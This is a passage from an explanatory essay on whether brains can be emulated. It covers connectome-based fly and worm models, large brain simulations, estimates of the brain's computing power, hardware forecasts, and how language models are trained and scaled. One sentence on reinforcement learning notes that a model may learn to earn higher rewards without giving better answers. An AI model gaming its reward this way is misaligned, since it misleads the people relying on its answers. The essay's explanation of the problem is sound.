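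Zanichelli and colleagues blame the slow progress on missing measurements, since researchers have recorded the electrical properties of only a few of the worm's neurons. In 2023 Gal Haspel and colleagues proposed activating the neurons systematically to measure how each one responds to its inputs. This would determine the function Albus calls H_k for each of the roughly 300 neurons.

### Predictions from the fly's wiring

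The adult fruit fly has become a better test of what researchers can predict from a brain's wiring. In 2024 the FlyWire project published a map of a female fly's brain, with about 140,000 neurons and more than 50 million synapses. Correcting the software's tracing took 33 person-years.

Janne Lappalainen and colleagues (2024) modelled about 45,000 neurons in the fly's visual system, taking the wiring from earlier, partial maps. They didn't know each neuron type's response speed, resting voltage or synaptic strength, so they found these values by training the network to report the direction and speed of movement in film clips. They didn't fit it to any recordings of neurons, but the trained network still reproduced measurements from flies, such as which cells respond to brightening, which to darkening, and which prefer movement in a particular direction. It did much worse when the researchers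 altered the wiring or swapped excitation and inhibition.

Most of those facts were already known, but the agreement is still good evidence because nobody had fitted the model to them. The method requires a small piece of theory, because Lappalainen and colleagues had to know that this circuit detects motion before they could train the model. Nobody can state the task of a whole human cortex that precisely.

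Philip Shiu and colleagues (2024) modelled more than 127,000 neurons of the FlyWire brain without training the model on a task. They gave all the neurons the same electrical properties. They set the strength of each connection to its number of synapses times a single constant, and made inhibitory connections negative. They tuned the constant so that activating the sugar-sensing neurons 100 times a second made a motor neuron for the proboscis, the fly's feeding tube, fire at about 80 per cent of its maximum rate.

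After fitting only this number, they predicted which neurons would respond to other tastes, which ones the fly needs for feeding, and which ones make it groom its antennae. Zanichelli and colleagues, who include Shiu, report that 91 per cent of 164 predictions agreed with experiments. That figure is hard to judge without knowing how well a simple guess would do, because most neurons have nothing to do with feeding and guessing "no effect" would often be right. The result is still striking for a model with one adjustable number.

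The model omits spontaneous firing and changes in synapses, and it treats dopamine as ordinary excitation. It is well suited to feeding and grooming because they depend largely on inherited circuits. Mineault points out that fly brains are very alike and function mainly according to their wiring, whereas much of the mammalian cortex's function depends on learning. A method that works for a fly's feeding circuit may therefore do much worse on a mammal.

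### Claims of an emulated fly

In March 2026 the start-up Eon Systems released a video of a virtual fly that moves about, rubs its front feet together and drinks. Its co-founder Alex Wissner-Gross called it the first whole-brain emulation to produce several behaviours in a body. The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly* pointed out that the brain model was based on Shiu's published model and that Eon had not released the new part, which connected the brain to the body. According to Futurism's *Researchers Upload Fly's Brain to Matrix, Let It Control Virtual Body*, Shiu is a senior scientist at Eon. The article also gives his model's accuracy as 95 per cent, but he and his co-authors reported 91 per cent in 2025.

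The connection between brain and body is important because the FlyWire map stops at the neck. Much of the circuitry that coordinates a fly's legs is in its nerve cord, which corresponds to a spinal cord. Eon used NeuroMechFly, a virtual body that could already walk because of other researchers' work. If the brain model only controlled when that body walked and which way it turned, most of the skill in the video would have come from that earlier work. Outsiders could not check this without the unreleased part.

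The newest map fills this gap. It covers a male fly's whole central nervous system, including the nerve cord, and has more than 166,000 neurons, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google maps entire brain and central nervous system*. Programmers soon connected it to Doom and Super Mario 64, and videos of virtual flies playing games spread widely in September 2026.

Mineault looked into the demonstrations whose code he could find. Most did not show a full loop from the senses to movement. The programmer of one, in which the fly plays the rhythm game Beat Saber, said that it had learned a single track and couldn't play others, so it made little use of what it saw. Other programmers had trained a flexible network on top of the connectome, and that network could have learned the game without the connectome. A simple check would be to replace the fly's wiring with random wiring of the same size and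 see whether the score falls. Writing six months after Eon's announcement, Mineault concluded that nobody had uploaded a fly, and that getting the full loop to work in an intact connectome "remains a research-grade problem".

### The jump to mammals

The maps cover whole nervous systems in small animals and tiny samples in large ones.

| Animal | Neurons | Largest map that shows synapses |
| --- | --- | --- |
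| Worm (*C. elegans*) | 300 | The whole nervous system |
| Larval zebrafish | 100,000 | The whole brain, traced by software but still being corrected in 2025 |
| Fruit fly | 140,000 in the brain | The whole central nervous system |
| Mouse | 70 million | 1 cubic millimetre, about 0.2 per cent of the brain |
| Human | 86 billion | 1 cubic millimetre, less than a millionth of the brain |

The MICrONS consortium published the mouse map in 2025. The consortium had recorded about 75,000 neurons in a living mouse's visual cortex, then mapped a cubic millimetre of the same tissue, with about 120,000 neurons and 523 million synapses. Researchers need both kinds of data to learn how wiring relates to activity, but rarely have them from one animal. The map was far from finished. By January 2025, people had corrected just over 1,700 of its axons, the long fibres that carry signals away from neurons.

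Eric Wang and colleagues (2025) predicted activity in the same part of the brain without wiring data. They trained a neural network on 900 minutes of recordings from mice watching films, along with the animals' eye and body movements. The network predicted how individual neurons would respond to new films, and its artificial neurons responded most strongly to the same edges and positions as the real ones. In the strict sense, this is a simulation, not an emulation. The result suggests that recordings alone may be enough to predict activity well, at least in parts of the brain that can be recorded.

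### IBM's rat-scale simulator

The largest simulations began long before there were maps to guide them. An IBM team's own summary, *FAQs and Summary* (Modha, 2007), describes a "rat-scale" model of the cortex with 55 million neurons and 442 billion synapses, and answers the question "Is it a Rat Brain?" with "No." The summary doesn't support Albus's 2008 statement that the team had simulated "the entire rat brain" at one-ninth of real speed.

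The model's neurons were simple and randomly connected, and there were too few of them to make up a whole rat brain, which has roughly 200 million. Each simulated second took 9 seconds to run only when the neurons fired once a second on average. At three times that rate, it would have taken 27 seconds.

Albus cited the simulation to show that computers could handle the brain's internal traffic, and it was fair evidence of that. If each neuron fired once per second, the simulator had to deliver about 440 billion signals per simulated second. But Modha conceded that the simulation "most certainly does not sniff cheese yet", and a random network can generate the same traffic without computing anything a rat needs.

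In 2009 Dharmendra Modha's team at IBM announced a cat-scale simulation with 1.6 billion neurons. The neuroscientist Henry Markram wrote to IBM calling the claim a hoax, because the model's neurons were nothing like a cat's.

### Blue Brain and the Human Brain Project

Markram had founded the Blue Brain Project in Lausanne in 2005 to simulate the cortex in much greater detail. The simulated neurons had realistic branches and ion channels, the pores in a cell membrane that let charged particles through. The project's most recent major model, from 2024, simulated part of a rat's cortex with 4.2 million neurons and 14.2 billion synapses.

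The project had no map of the wiring, so its software inferred one. It placed neurons of 60 shapes in a virtual block of tissue, put possible synapses wherever an axon passed close to another neuron's branches, then removed most of them to match the measured density. This method assumes that nearness largely determines which neurons connect. Later maps have shown more selective wiring in some places, including the cerebellum.

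The team fitted the ion channels to recordings from single cells and adjusted the background input until the spontaneous activity looked realistic. They then recreated five laboratory experiments. They had used two of these for calibration, so the other three are better tests. The model gave realistic responses to a simulated movement of the whiskers, although it was meant to represent a part of the cortex that doesn't specialise in whiskers.

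The neuroscientist Yves Frégnac objected that the method produces a brain whose connections are realistic only statistically. Eve Marder has shown that quite different combinations of ion channels and synapses can produce the same activity. Matching recordings therefore can't establish that the model works for the same reasons as the tissue, which is what an emulation requires.

At a conference in Oxford in 2009, Markram said it was possible to build a human brain within ten years. In 2013 the European Commission chose his Human Brain Project for a ten-year programme with a planned budget of about €1 billion. In July 2014 neuroscientists threatened to boycott the project in an open letter, which more than 800 people eventually signed. They complained that the project was badly run and too narrow, especially after its leaders had dropped cognitive neuroscience from the core programme. Mediators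 largely agreed with them in 2015, and the project changed its priorities and its management, with Markram losing control of it.

The project ended in September 2023 after spending about €600 million. Its scientists produced a detailed atlas of the human brain, a shared research platform called EBRAINS, new brain-inspired computers, and models of individual patients' brains that doctors were testing for use in planning epilepsy surgery. They did not simulate a human brain in the detail Markram had promised. The results were useful, but they were mostly tools for studying the brain, so they do little to support the idea that enough money and computing power would soon produce a working copy.

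### Why full scale proves little about function

In November 2025 a Japanese and American team, including Tadashi Yamazaki and Anton Arkhipov, announced a simulation of a whole mouse cortex on the supercomputer Fugaku. It had about 9 million neurons, 26 billion synapses and 86 regions, and took up to 32 seconds to simulate one second of activity. IBM's simulator was faster, even though it had 17 times as many synapses and ran on a computer thousands of times less powerful. The new model was slower because it divided each neuron into many parts and calculated the voltage in each. The team had to estimate most of the connections from statistics, and the model's synapses could not learn.

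Other teams have reached human scale with simpler neurons. Yamazaki and colleagues had earlier simulated a cerebellum with 68 billion neurons, running more than 500 times slower than real time. It reproduced a reflex that moves the eyes to follow a moving scene, with its Purkinje cells firing 50 to 80 times a second. That counts as a test of function, but it was easy to pass because the rates in animals range from 20 to 100.

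Wenlian Lu and colleagues in China simulated 86 billion neurons and 47.8 trillion synapses on about 14,000 graphics processors. After they adjusted the model to match a person's brain scans, its signals across the cortex correlated with the scans at about 0.75. Each point in such a scan averages the activity of hundreds of thousands of neurons, so a great many different networks could produce the same scan, and most of them would not think.

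The builders of a simulation choose how many neurons it has. Running it shows that the computer has enough memory and speed for that many copies of the chosen equations, but not that the equations and connections are right. Similarly, a random circuit of 3,510 transistors would be as large as the 6502 but would not play Donkey Kong. Better evidence comes from predicting measurements that weren't used to fit the model, and from showing that the predictions fail when the wiring is scrambled. By this standard, the evidence that a model reproduces brain function is much stronger for the fly models, with fewer than 130,000 neurons, than for the model with 86 billion.

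### Costs and bottlenecks

Brain mapping is getting cheaper. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that the original worm map cost about $16,500 per neuron in today's money and recent zebrafish projects about $100. At $100 per neuron, a mouse brain would cost $7 billion and a human brain $8.6 trillion. With the same methods, the real figures would be higher because mammalian neurons are larger and harder to trace. Zanichelli and colleagues still expect comprehensive mouse programmes to need between $100 million and a few billion dollars, assuming that better software will take over most of the correcting. That assumption seems reasonable, because recent software has cut important tracing errors by a factor of ten or more.

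Imaging a mouse brain in five years would take 40 to 50 of the fastest electron microscopes, and the images would fill about an exabyte, or a billion gigabytes. Imaging a human brain in ten years would take about 30,000 electron microscopes, and the images would fill more than 2,000 exabytes. New methods may help, such as swelling the tissue so that its synapses are visible under ordinary light microscopes. These methods also preserve some of the molecular information that electron microscopes miss.

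Recording activity is harder, because it requires a living brain. A microscope can scan a dead brain for years, but a recording has to keep up with neurons that fire and fall silent within milliseconds. Light also scatters too much to show single cells more than about 1.5 millimetres deep in a mouse brain. The most complete simultaneous recordings so far cover about 80 per cent of a zebrafish larva's brain and half of the worm's neurons, and neither was fast enough to catch every impulse. Zanichelli and colleagues think complete single-neuron recordings of the human brain will probably never be possible.

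If they are right, nobody will be able to measure H_k for every neuron in a human brain. Researchers would have to infer it from each neuron's shape, connections and molecules, using rules learned from animals small enough to map and record completely. One group has recorded about 70,000 neurons in a single zebrafish larva and is mapping the same fish's wiring, which could provide a first test. Rules that predicted what a neuron does from its structure would be a substantial theory of neurons, though not of minds. Copying a brain therefore doesn't require a theory of the cortex, but it probably still requires some theory.

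According to The Decoder, Eon plans to emulate a mouse brain within two years of its fly announcement, or by 2028. Emulation in the strict sense would require a complete map of a mouse brain and a reliable way to infer how its 70 million neurons behave, and nobody had either in October 2026.

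## Whether there is enough computing power

Someone with a complete map of a brain and the rule each neuron follows would still need a computer fast enough to simulate it. Albus's fifth premise was that computers were nearly powerful enough. In his talk, he estimated that the brain performs 10^13 to 10^16 operations per second, without showing how he got that range, and that the best supercomputer of the day performed about 10^13. If the lower figure for the brain was right, a computer as powerful as a brain already existed when he spoke but lacked the necessary program.

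AI Impacts (2015), a research project on the future of AI, collected estimates of the brain's computing power ranging from 10^12 to 10^28 FLOP/s. The estimates vary this much mostly because people disagree about how much of the brain's biology a computer has to reproduce.

### Counting signals at synapses

The most common method multiplies three numbers:

FLOP/s = synapses × signals per synapse per second × FLOP per signal

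The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith consulted more than 30 experts for his report to the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020). The report assumes 10^14 to 10^15 synapses, 0.1 to 1 signals per second at each synapse, and 1 to 100 FLOP per signal. Multiplying these gives a range of 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s.

Earlier writers often assumed that neurons fire much faster. In 1999 Ray Kurzweil multiplied 10^11 neurons by 1,000 connections for each neuron and 200 calculations a second for each connection, to get 2 × 10^16 calculations a second. But Peter Lennie calculated in 2003 that if the cortex's neurons averaged even 1.8 impulses a second, they would use more energy than the whole brain normally consumes. At one impulse a second, Kurzweil's total falls to 10^14.

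The number of FLOP per signal is the most uncertain of the three. An impulse arriving at a synapse slightly raises or lowers the receiving neuron's voltage, which a computer can represent with one addition. Rahul Sarpeshkar allowed 40 FLOP to follow how the effect rises and fades over 20 milliseconds. Carlsmith's upper figure of 100 covers this and leaves some room for processes that nobody yet understands.

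A simulation must also work out when each neuron fires. The brain has at least a thousand times fewer neurons than synapses, but the computer may have to update each neuron a thousand times a second, even when no signal arrives. The leaky integrate-and-fire model requires about 10^4 FLOP/s per neuron, or 10^15 for 10^11 neurons. Hodgkin and Huxley's equations require about 10^6 per neuron, or 10^17 in all. In 2020 David Beniaguev and colleagues trained a seven-layer neural network to imitate a detailed model of a single cortical neuron. Networks of this kind can require 10^7 to 10^10 FLOP/s per neuron, or 10^18 to 10^21 for the whole brain.

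That last result shows that a neuron's behaviour can be complicated, but not that thinking depends on all the complications. Carlsmith noticed that experts tend either to accept a simple model until somebody shows that it leaves out something important, or to assume that every detail matters until somebody shows that it doesn't. The available experiments can't settle which approach is right, because nobody knows what task most circuits perform, so nobody can check whether a simplified version still performs it.

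Learning seems to add less computation than one might expect. Several experts told Carlsmith that it would roughly double the amount required, as it does in an artificial network that uses backpropagation. He also doubted that glia, the brain's non-neuronal cells, would add much, because they use little energy.

Carlsmith concluded that 10^15 FLOP/s is more likely than not to be enough, given the right software, and that there is less than a 10 per cent chance that the task requires more than 10^21. He admits that the experts he interviewed may have leaned towards low figures. He also estimated how much computing power would be enough, which may be much more than the minimum. He compares the problem to counting the bricks in an old bridge to learn how many are enough to build one, when a better design might need fewer.

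### Scaling up from the retina

The roboticist Hans Moravec started from a part of the brain whose job computers could already do. The retina reports edges and movements at about a million points, ten times a second. Moravec (1998), in *Brains, Eyes and Computers*, reckoned that a robot's vision program needs about 100 instructions for each such report, so matching the retina takes

100 × 1,000,000 × 10 = 10^9 instructions per second

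He took the brain to be 100,000 times as large as the retina, which gives 10^14 for the whole brain.

The factor of 100,000 is the weakest part of the calculation. Moravec also estimated that the retina has 100 million neurons and the brain 100 billion, only 1,000 times as many. Scaling by the number of neurons would have given him 10^12. Ralph Merkle made a similar calculation in 1989 and got a range of 10^12 to 10^14. Either way, the method assumes that the rest of the brain does as much work per gram or per cell as the retina, which has an unusually simple job.

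The figure of 100 instructions is also open to doubt. It amounts to 1,000 instructions per second for each of the retina's output cells, whereas some neural networks that predict these cells' impulses need at least 10^7 FLOP/s per cell. The networks reproduce the cells' behaviour much more closely, but nobody knows how much of that accuracy sight requires, and their designers weren't trying to save computing power. For reasons like these, Carlsmith gives little weight to estimates based on the retina.

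### Choosing a level of detail

A third method is to decide what a simulation must keep track of and then count the updates. Sandberg and Bostrom did this for several levels of detail in their 2008 plan for brain emulation, a report of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. They also forecast when $1 million would buy the necessary computer, using the trend for supercomputers and the slower trend for ordinary computers.

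| What the simulation tracks | Items | FLOP/s | Affordable for $1 million |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Groups of neurons | 10^13 connections | 10^15 | 2008 or 2023 |
| Impulses of single neurons | 10^15 connections | 10^18 | 2019 or 2042 |
| Electrical state of each part of a neuron | 10^16 variables | 10^22 | 2033 or 2068 |
| Amounts of each small molecule in each part | 10^18 variables | 10^25 | 2044 or 2087 |
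| Movements of single molecules | 10^25 molecules | 10^43 | 2111 or 2201 |

The choice of level changes the answer by a factor of 10^28, so errors in the other numbers hardly matter. Sandberg and Bostrom's figure of 10^18 for single neurons seems to be wrong. As Carlsmith pointed out, their assumptions of 10^15 connections, 10 FLOP for each and 1,000 updates a second multiply to 10^19. Their figure is higher than Carlsmith's mainly because they update every synapse each millisecond, even when no signal has arrived. A program that updates a synapse only when it receives a signal can skip nearly all of this work.

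In an informal poll at a workshop on emulation, participants thought that the necessary level lay somewhere between the second row and the fourth. Physics gives a reason to doubt the higher end. Rolf Landauer argued in 1961 that erasing one bit of information uses at least kT ln 2 of energy, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the temperature. At body temperature this comes to about 3 × 10^-21 joules. The brain runs on about 20 watts, so it can erase at most

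20 / (3 × 10^-21) ≈ 7 × 10^21 bits per second

A simulation that needs 10^25 FLOP/s therefore probably uses most of its operations to model chemistry that does no computing. The argument isn't conclusive, because the limit applies only to operations that erase information. But cells waste a great deal of energy, so the true figure is probably far below the limit.

Sandberg and Bostrom's faster forecast was much too optimistic about dates. At the price Carlsmith gives, $1 million bought about 100 of Nvidia's V100 processors in 2020. Together they could perform about 10^16 FLOP/s, a hundredth of the figure the forecast gave for 2019.

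### A supercomputer shared among a million cortical units

Albus's own estimate of 2008 works the other way round. Albus began with a computer and asked how much of it each part of the cortex would get. He took a supercomputer that could do 3 × 10^14 FLOP/s and divided it among a million of his cortical units:

3 × 10^14 / 10^6 = 3 × 10^8 FLOP/s per unit

He wanted every unit to finish a cycle of work in 5 milliseconds, which makes 200 cycles a second:

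3 × 10^8 / 200 = 1.5 million FLOP per unit per cycle

He thought this "seems adequate" for the operations he had in mind. But he had not written those operations as a program and counted them, so the calculation shows how much computing power a supercomputer could provide for each unit, but not whether that is enough. That computing power must also cover the deeper structures he counted as part of each unit, including in some cases the cerebellum.

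Still, a budget of 1.5 million FLOPs is within reason. By Albus's figures, a hypercolumn contains roughly 10,000 to 25,000 neurons. If each has between 1,000 and 10,000 synapses and fires once a second, the hypercolumn's synapses receive between 50,000 and 1.25 million signals every 5 milliseconds. At one FLOP per signal, the budget would cover them all but leave less for computing when each neuron fires and for the deeper structures. Albus's budget is thus close to the minimum needed to process every synaptic signal, and a unit that summarised its neurons' work could presumably run on less.

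Albus was less confident about communication. Each unit's output has to reach the other units before the next cycle starts. Suppose each unit sends 1,000 numbers of 4 bytes each to 1,000 others. A million units would then send 4 × 10^12 bytes every cycle, or 800 terabytes a second. If each unit sent a single number to ten others, they would send only 8 gigabytes a second, which a cheap computer could handle. These two guesses differ by a factor of 100,000, so he was right to ask neuroscientists for better information.

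Hardware has since developed as he feared. Zanichelli and colleagues report that peak FLOP/s has grown about threefold every two years, but the speed at which chips read memory has grown only 1.6-fold and the speed of connections between chips 1.4-fold. Over twenty years, those rates multiply FLOP/s by about 59,000, memory speed by 110 and connection speed by 29. *The State of Brain Emulation Report 2025 Launched* therefore identifies memory capacity and the connections between chips, rather than processing power, as the main hardware limits on simulating a mammal's brain.

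### The $1,000 computer

In the talk, Albus also forecast that a $1,000 personal computer would perform 10^10 operations per second by 2005 and ten times as many every five years after that, reaching 10^14 by 2025 and 10^15 by 2030. He did not say what kind of operation he meant. The natural reading is arithmetic on 32-bit numbers, which are precise to about seven decimal digits.

Since about 2010 the fastest part of a home computer has been its graphics card. The table compares the forecast with hardware that would fit into a $1,000 machine of the time. The speeds are peaks calculated from the makers' specifications, and real programs run slower.

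| Year | Forecast | Hardware and launch price | 32-bit operations per second |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2005 | 10^10 | 3 GHz Pentium 4 processor | 1.2 × 10^10 |
| 2010 | 10^11 | GeForce GTX 460 card, $229 | 9 × 10^11 |
| 2015 | 10^12 | GeForce GTX 970 card, $329 | 4 × 10^12 |
| 2020 | 10^13 | GeForce RTX 3070 card, $499 | 2 × 10^13 |
| 2025 | 10^14 | GeForce RTX 5070 card, $549 | 3 × 10^13 |

Albus's forecast was excellent for its first twenty years, and if anything a little cautious. Progress then slowed sharply. Between 2020 and 2025, the speed of a $1,000 computer rose by half instead of the tenfold he expected, so in 2025 it had about a third of the power he had predicted.

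Adjusting for inflation makes a small difference. In 2025 it took about $1,800 to buy what $1,000 had bought in 2001. An $1,800 computer could include an RTX 5070 Ti, a $749 card that performs about 4.4 × 10^13 operations per second. Nvidia's RTX 5090 passed 10^14 in January 2025, but the card alone cost $1,999.

Precision makes a much bigger difference. With 8-bit numbers, which can take only 256 values, the RTX 5070 can perform about 2.5 × 10^14 operations per second, well above Albus's forecast. With the 64-bit numbers that scientists use to simulate weather or explosions, it can perform about 5 × 10^11, which is 200 times fewer than he forecast. Carlsmith guessed that 8 bits would be precise enough for signals at synapses, since one study found that a synapse's strength can store about 4.7 bits. So Albus's forecast for 2025 was about right for the purpose he had in mind.

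In early 2026 these were still Nvidia's current consumer cards, and a shortage of memory chips was pushing up the price of computers. To reach 10^15 by 2030 in 8-bit arithmetic, a $1,000 machine would have to become about four times faster, which seems possible. If the target is measured in 32-bit arithmetic, the machine would have to become more than thirty times faster, which does not seem possible.

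Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, similarly predicted that cheap machines would match the brain in the 2020s. By his figure of 10^14 instructions per second, he was about right on speed. But he also expected memory to grow in step with speed. He had observed that computers usually have about a megabyte of memory for every million instructions per second, and he gave the brain the same ratio, with 100 trillion synapses at one byte each, or 100 terabytes. A typical $1,000 computer in 2025 had 16 or 32 gigabytes, at least 3,000 times less than a mind of that size would need.

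### What the largest machines can do

The supercomputer El Capitan, at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California, led the Top500 ranking in November 2025 with about 1.8 × 10^18 FLOP/s in 64-bit arithmetic. That is 180,000 times the figure Albus gave for the best machine of 2001. AI clusters are faster, though at lower precision. In 2024 xAI opened one in Memphis with 100,000 Nvidia H100 processors. Each can do about 10^15 FLOP/s in 16-bit arithmetic, for a combined peak of about 10^20 FLOP/s. Several companies have since built larger clusters.

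If Carlsmith's central estimate is right, a single H100 performs enough arithmetic to match a brain. It also has more than three times the total computing power that Albus wanted for his million units. El Capitan could supply the 10^18 operations per second that Sandberg and Bostrom estimated for simulating a brain at the level of single neurons. They estimated 10^22 for a simulation that includes the neurons' electrical details, which even a hundred clusters the size of xAI's would only just reach.

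Memory changes the picture again. Take the modest case of 10^14 synapses, one byte for each, and one signal a second at each:

| Requirement | Amount | Number of H100s |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Arithmetic, at one FLOP per signal | 10^14 FLOP/s | One-tenth |
| Reading each synapse when a signal arrives | 10^14 bytes per second | 30 |
| Holding all the synapses in fast memory | 10^14 bytes | 1,250 |

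At about $30,000 each, 1,250 chips would cost nearly $40 million, and most of their arithmetic circuits would stand idle. The second row also overstates what the chips can do, because they read scattered bytes much more slowly than long continuous runs. Carlsmith set such problems aside by assuming that memory and communication would be sufficient, and warned readers not to infer from his figures that any particular computer could do the job. He mentions the neuroscientist Eugene Izhikevich, who lacked the 10,000 terabytes he needed to store the synapses of a simulated brain. Izhikevich instead had his program regenerate the brain's wiring at every time step, which replaced memory with extra arithmetic.

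None of these machines is nearly as energy-efficient as the brain. El Capitan uses about 30 megawatts, as much as 1.5 million brains. One H100 uses up to 700 watts, as much as 35 brains, so the 1,250 in the table could use as much as 44,000 brains. The brain saves energy partly by storing information in the synapses that process it, so it doesn't have to move data between a memory and a processor. A data centre can supply enough power for one engineered mind, but power is a serious barrier for a robot that has to carry its own battery, and for Albus's hope of a laptop equivalent to the human brain.

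### Running a mind and producing one

These estimates are all for running a mind that already exists. Training compute, the total number of FLOP used to produce a learned system, is separate and usually far larger. Carlsmith gives the example of an image classifier that needs about 10^10 FLOP to label a photograph but took about 10^19, a billion times as many, to train.

Albus left the computing needed for training out of his estimate because he expected people to design most of a mind by hand. Moravec anticipated the need for it. In *Brains, Eyes and Computers*, he imagined that factories would train robots on computers perhaps 1,000 times as powerful as the ones the robots carried, then copy the result into every robot. The manufacturer would have to do the training only once, whereas every animal has to learn for itself.

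To estimate how much training a mind might need, some people look at how much computing a person does while growing up. Thirty years is about 9.5 × 10^8 seconds, so at 10^15 FLOP/s,

10^15 × 9.5 × 10^8 ≈ 10^24 FLOP

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the computing behind AI, estimated that xAI used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP to train its language model Grok 4. This was Epoch's largest published estimate as of September 2025, and it is 500 times the figure of 10^24 FLOP for a human life. At 40 per cent of its peak speed, xAI's original cluster could perform 10^24 FLOP in about seven hours.

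The comparison depends heavily on the estimate for the brain. With Carlsmith's range of 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s, a brain would perform between 10^22 and 10^26 FLOP in thirty years, still less than Epoch's figure for Grok 4. At 10^21 FLOP/s, the total would be 10^30 FLOP, or 2,000 times the Grok 4 figure.

Even if 10^24 is correct for a person, it may be the wrong quantity to compare, because evolution has already shaped the brain a baby learns with. In a 2020 draft report for Open Philanthropy, Ajeya Cotra estimated the computation in all animals' nervous systems over the history of evolution at about 10^41 FLOP. The same cluster would need about 80 trillion years to do that much computation. If engineers had to repeat evolution's whole search, no foreseeable computer would be enough.

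Engineers almost certainly don't have to repeat all of evolution's search. Natural selection was not directed at intelligence, and most of the animals it produced were insects, worms and other creatures far from the human line. Moravec also pointed out that the human genome holds only a few billion bits. That is far too little to specify 100 trillion synapses, so most of what an adult knows must come from experience. What evolution passed on must be compact, perhaps an architecture, some learning rules and a set of drives. But a compact design can still take a very long search to find, and we can't work out how long from the size of the genome.

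People also learn from different data. A child hears perhaps 100 million words by the age of 13, whereas Meta trained its Llama 3 models on about 15 trillion tokens, which are words or pieces of words. But the child also sees and handles the things the words refer to, chooses what to try next, and has adults who correct her mistakes. A machine that learned only from text might need more computing to reach the same understanding, or might never reach it.

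Finally, a FLOP achieves more with a better algorithm. In 2024 researchers at Epoch and their colleagues estimated that the computing needed to train a language model to a given standard had been halving about every eight months. At that rate, a result that took 5 × 10^26 FLOP would take about 8 × 10^24 four years later. Better algorithms could therefore bring the training compute for an engineered mind within reach of existing computers. But the researchers measured the halving on tasks that models could already do, so it gives no starting figure for abilities that no method has yet produced.

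## Systems that learn general abilities without a theory of the brain

The most capable machines of 2026 got most of their abilities from training. Albus had expected training to play a minor part, and he wanted to work out the brain's architecture before turning to learning.

The engineers who built today's language models worked in the opposite order. They chose an architecture by hand, usually the transformer, a network design that Google researchers published in 2017, but a transformer is a stack of nearly identical layers, with no separate parts for modelling the world, judging values or planning. Albus also thought that learning changes relatively few places in the brain, whereas training a language model typically adjusts all its parameters, which number hundreds of billions in a large model and set the strengths of its connections.

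### Learning to predict text

A new network's parameters are random numbers, and its predictions are worthless. Training improves them by repeating the same steps on trillions of tokens:

1. The network reads a passage and gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next.
2. A program looks up the token that really came next and calculates the loss, −ln p, where p is the probability the network gave to that token.
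3. Backpropagation works out the slope for each parameter, meaning how much the loss would change if that parameter changed slightly.
4. The program moves each parameter θ a small step in the direction that lowers the loss: θ ← θ − η × slope. The learning rate η sets the size of the step.

Suppose the passage is "The train left at two and the journey took three hours, so it arrived at". If the network gives "five" a probability of 0.2, the loss is 1.61, and if the update raises that probability to 0.25, the loss falls to 1.39. To do well on many such sentences with different times, the network has to learn something that works like addition, so predicting text can teach it more than which words tend to go together.

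Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026), in *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, write the average loss over T predictions as

L(θ) = −(1/T) Σ ln p(x_{n+1} | x_1, …, x_n)

where x_1 to x_n are the tokens so far and x_{n+1} is the next one. The formula doesn't mention grammar, facts or reasoning. Whatever the network learns about them, it learns because they help it predict.

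### Learning from success

A network trained only to predict text may continue a question with another question instead of answering it. Developers therefore train it further, often with reinforcement learning. Suppose the model makes four attempts at a maths problem, and a checking program gives the correct attempt 1 and the other three 0. The average score is 0.25, so the correct attempt is 0.75 above average and the others are 0.25 below. Training then makes the correct attempt more likely and the others less likely, in proportion to these differences. The model doesn't need to be shown a solution, but it has to succeed sometimes, because if all four attempts score 0, there is no difference to learn from.

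In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that this kind of training had raised a model's score on an American school mathematics competition from 15.6 to 71 per cent. The method works best for mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the result. For essays or advice, developers usually train another network to predict which answers people will prefer, and use its predictions as the reward. The model may then learn to earn higher rewards without giving better answers, much as the program in the boat race collected points without finishing.

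### Predicting the loss from size and data

Training a large model is too expensive to repeat, so developers want to know beforehand how well it will do. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models at DeepMind and fitted their final losses with the formula

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss that even a perfect predictor would have, because nobody can be certain what a writer will say next. A/N^α is the extra loss from the network's limited size, and B/D^β is the extra loss from its limited training.

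The fitted constants were E = 1.6934, A = 406.4, α = 0.3392, B = 410.7 and β = 0.2849. The team tested its conclusions with a model called Chinchilla, which has 70 billion parameters and trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. For this model, the formula gives

A/N^α = 406.4 / (7 × 10^10)^0.3392 = 0.085

B/D^β = 410.7 / (1.4 × 10^12)^0.2849 = 0.142

L = 1.693 + 0.085 + 0.142 = 1.92

The loss is measured in nats per token (*Practical Scaling Laws*, 2026), which means it uses natural logarithms. At a loss of 1.92, the model is on average about as uncertain as if it were choosing among e^1.92 ≈ 7 equally likely tokens.

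DeepMind's earlier model Gopher had 280 billion parameters but trained on only 300 billion tokens. Training compute is roughly 6 × N × D FLOP, so Gopher and Chinchilla took about the same amount to train. The loss formula gives Gopher a loss of 1.97, worse than Chinchilla's, and Chinchilla did beat Gopher on a wide range of tests. Earlier researchers had recommended using most additional compute for a larger model. With ten times the compute, they advised making the model 5.5 times larger and using 1.8 times as much data. Hoffmann and colleagues found that both should grow equally, by a factor of about 3.2.

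The constants were wrong. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) reconstructed 240 of the data points from a published graph and refitted the formula. They noticed that the original team had reported an implausibly small margin of error that would have required about 600,000 training runs. The original team confirmed that its fitting program had stopped too early. The new constants are E = 1.8172, A = 482.01, α = 0.3478, B = 2085.43 and β = 0.3658.

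| Model and constants | E | Loss from limited size | Loss from limited data | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chinchilla, 2022 | 1.693 | 0.085 | 0.142 | 1.92 |
| Gopher, 2022 | 1.693 | 0.053 | 0.221 | 1.97 |
| Chinchilla, 2024 | 1.817 | 0.081 | 0.075 | 1.97 |
| Gopher, 2024 | 1.817 | 0.050 | 0.132 | 2.00 |

The totals hardly change, and Chinchilla still comes out ahead. But the new fit roughly halves the share of Chinchilla's loss attributed to limited data, and leaves less room for improvement overall. A formula can therefore predict the loss well even when the terms meant to explain it are badly wrong.

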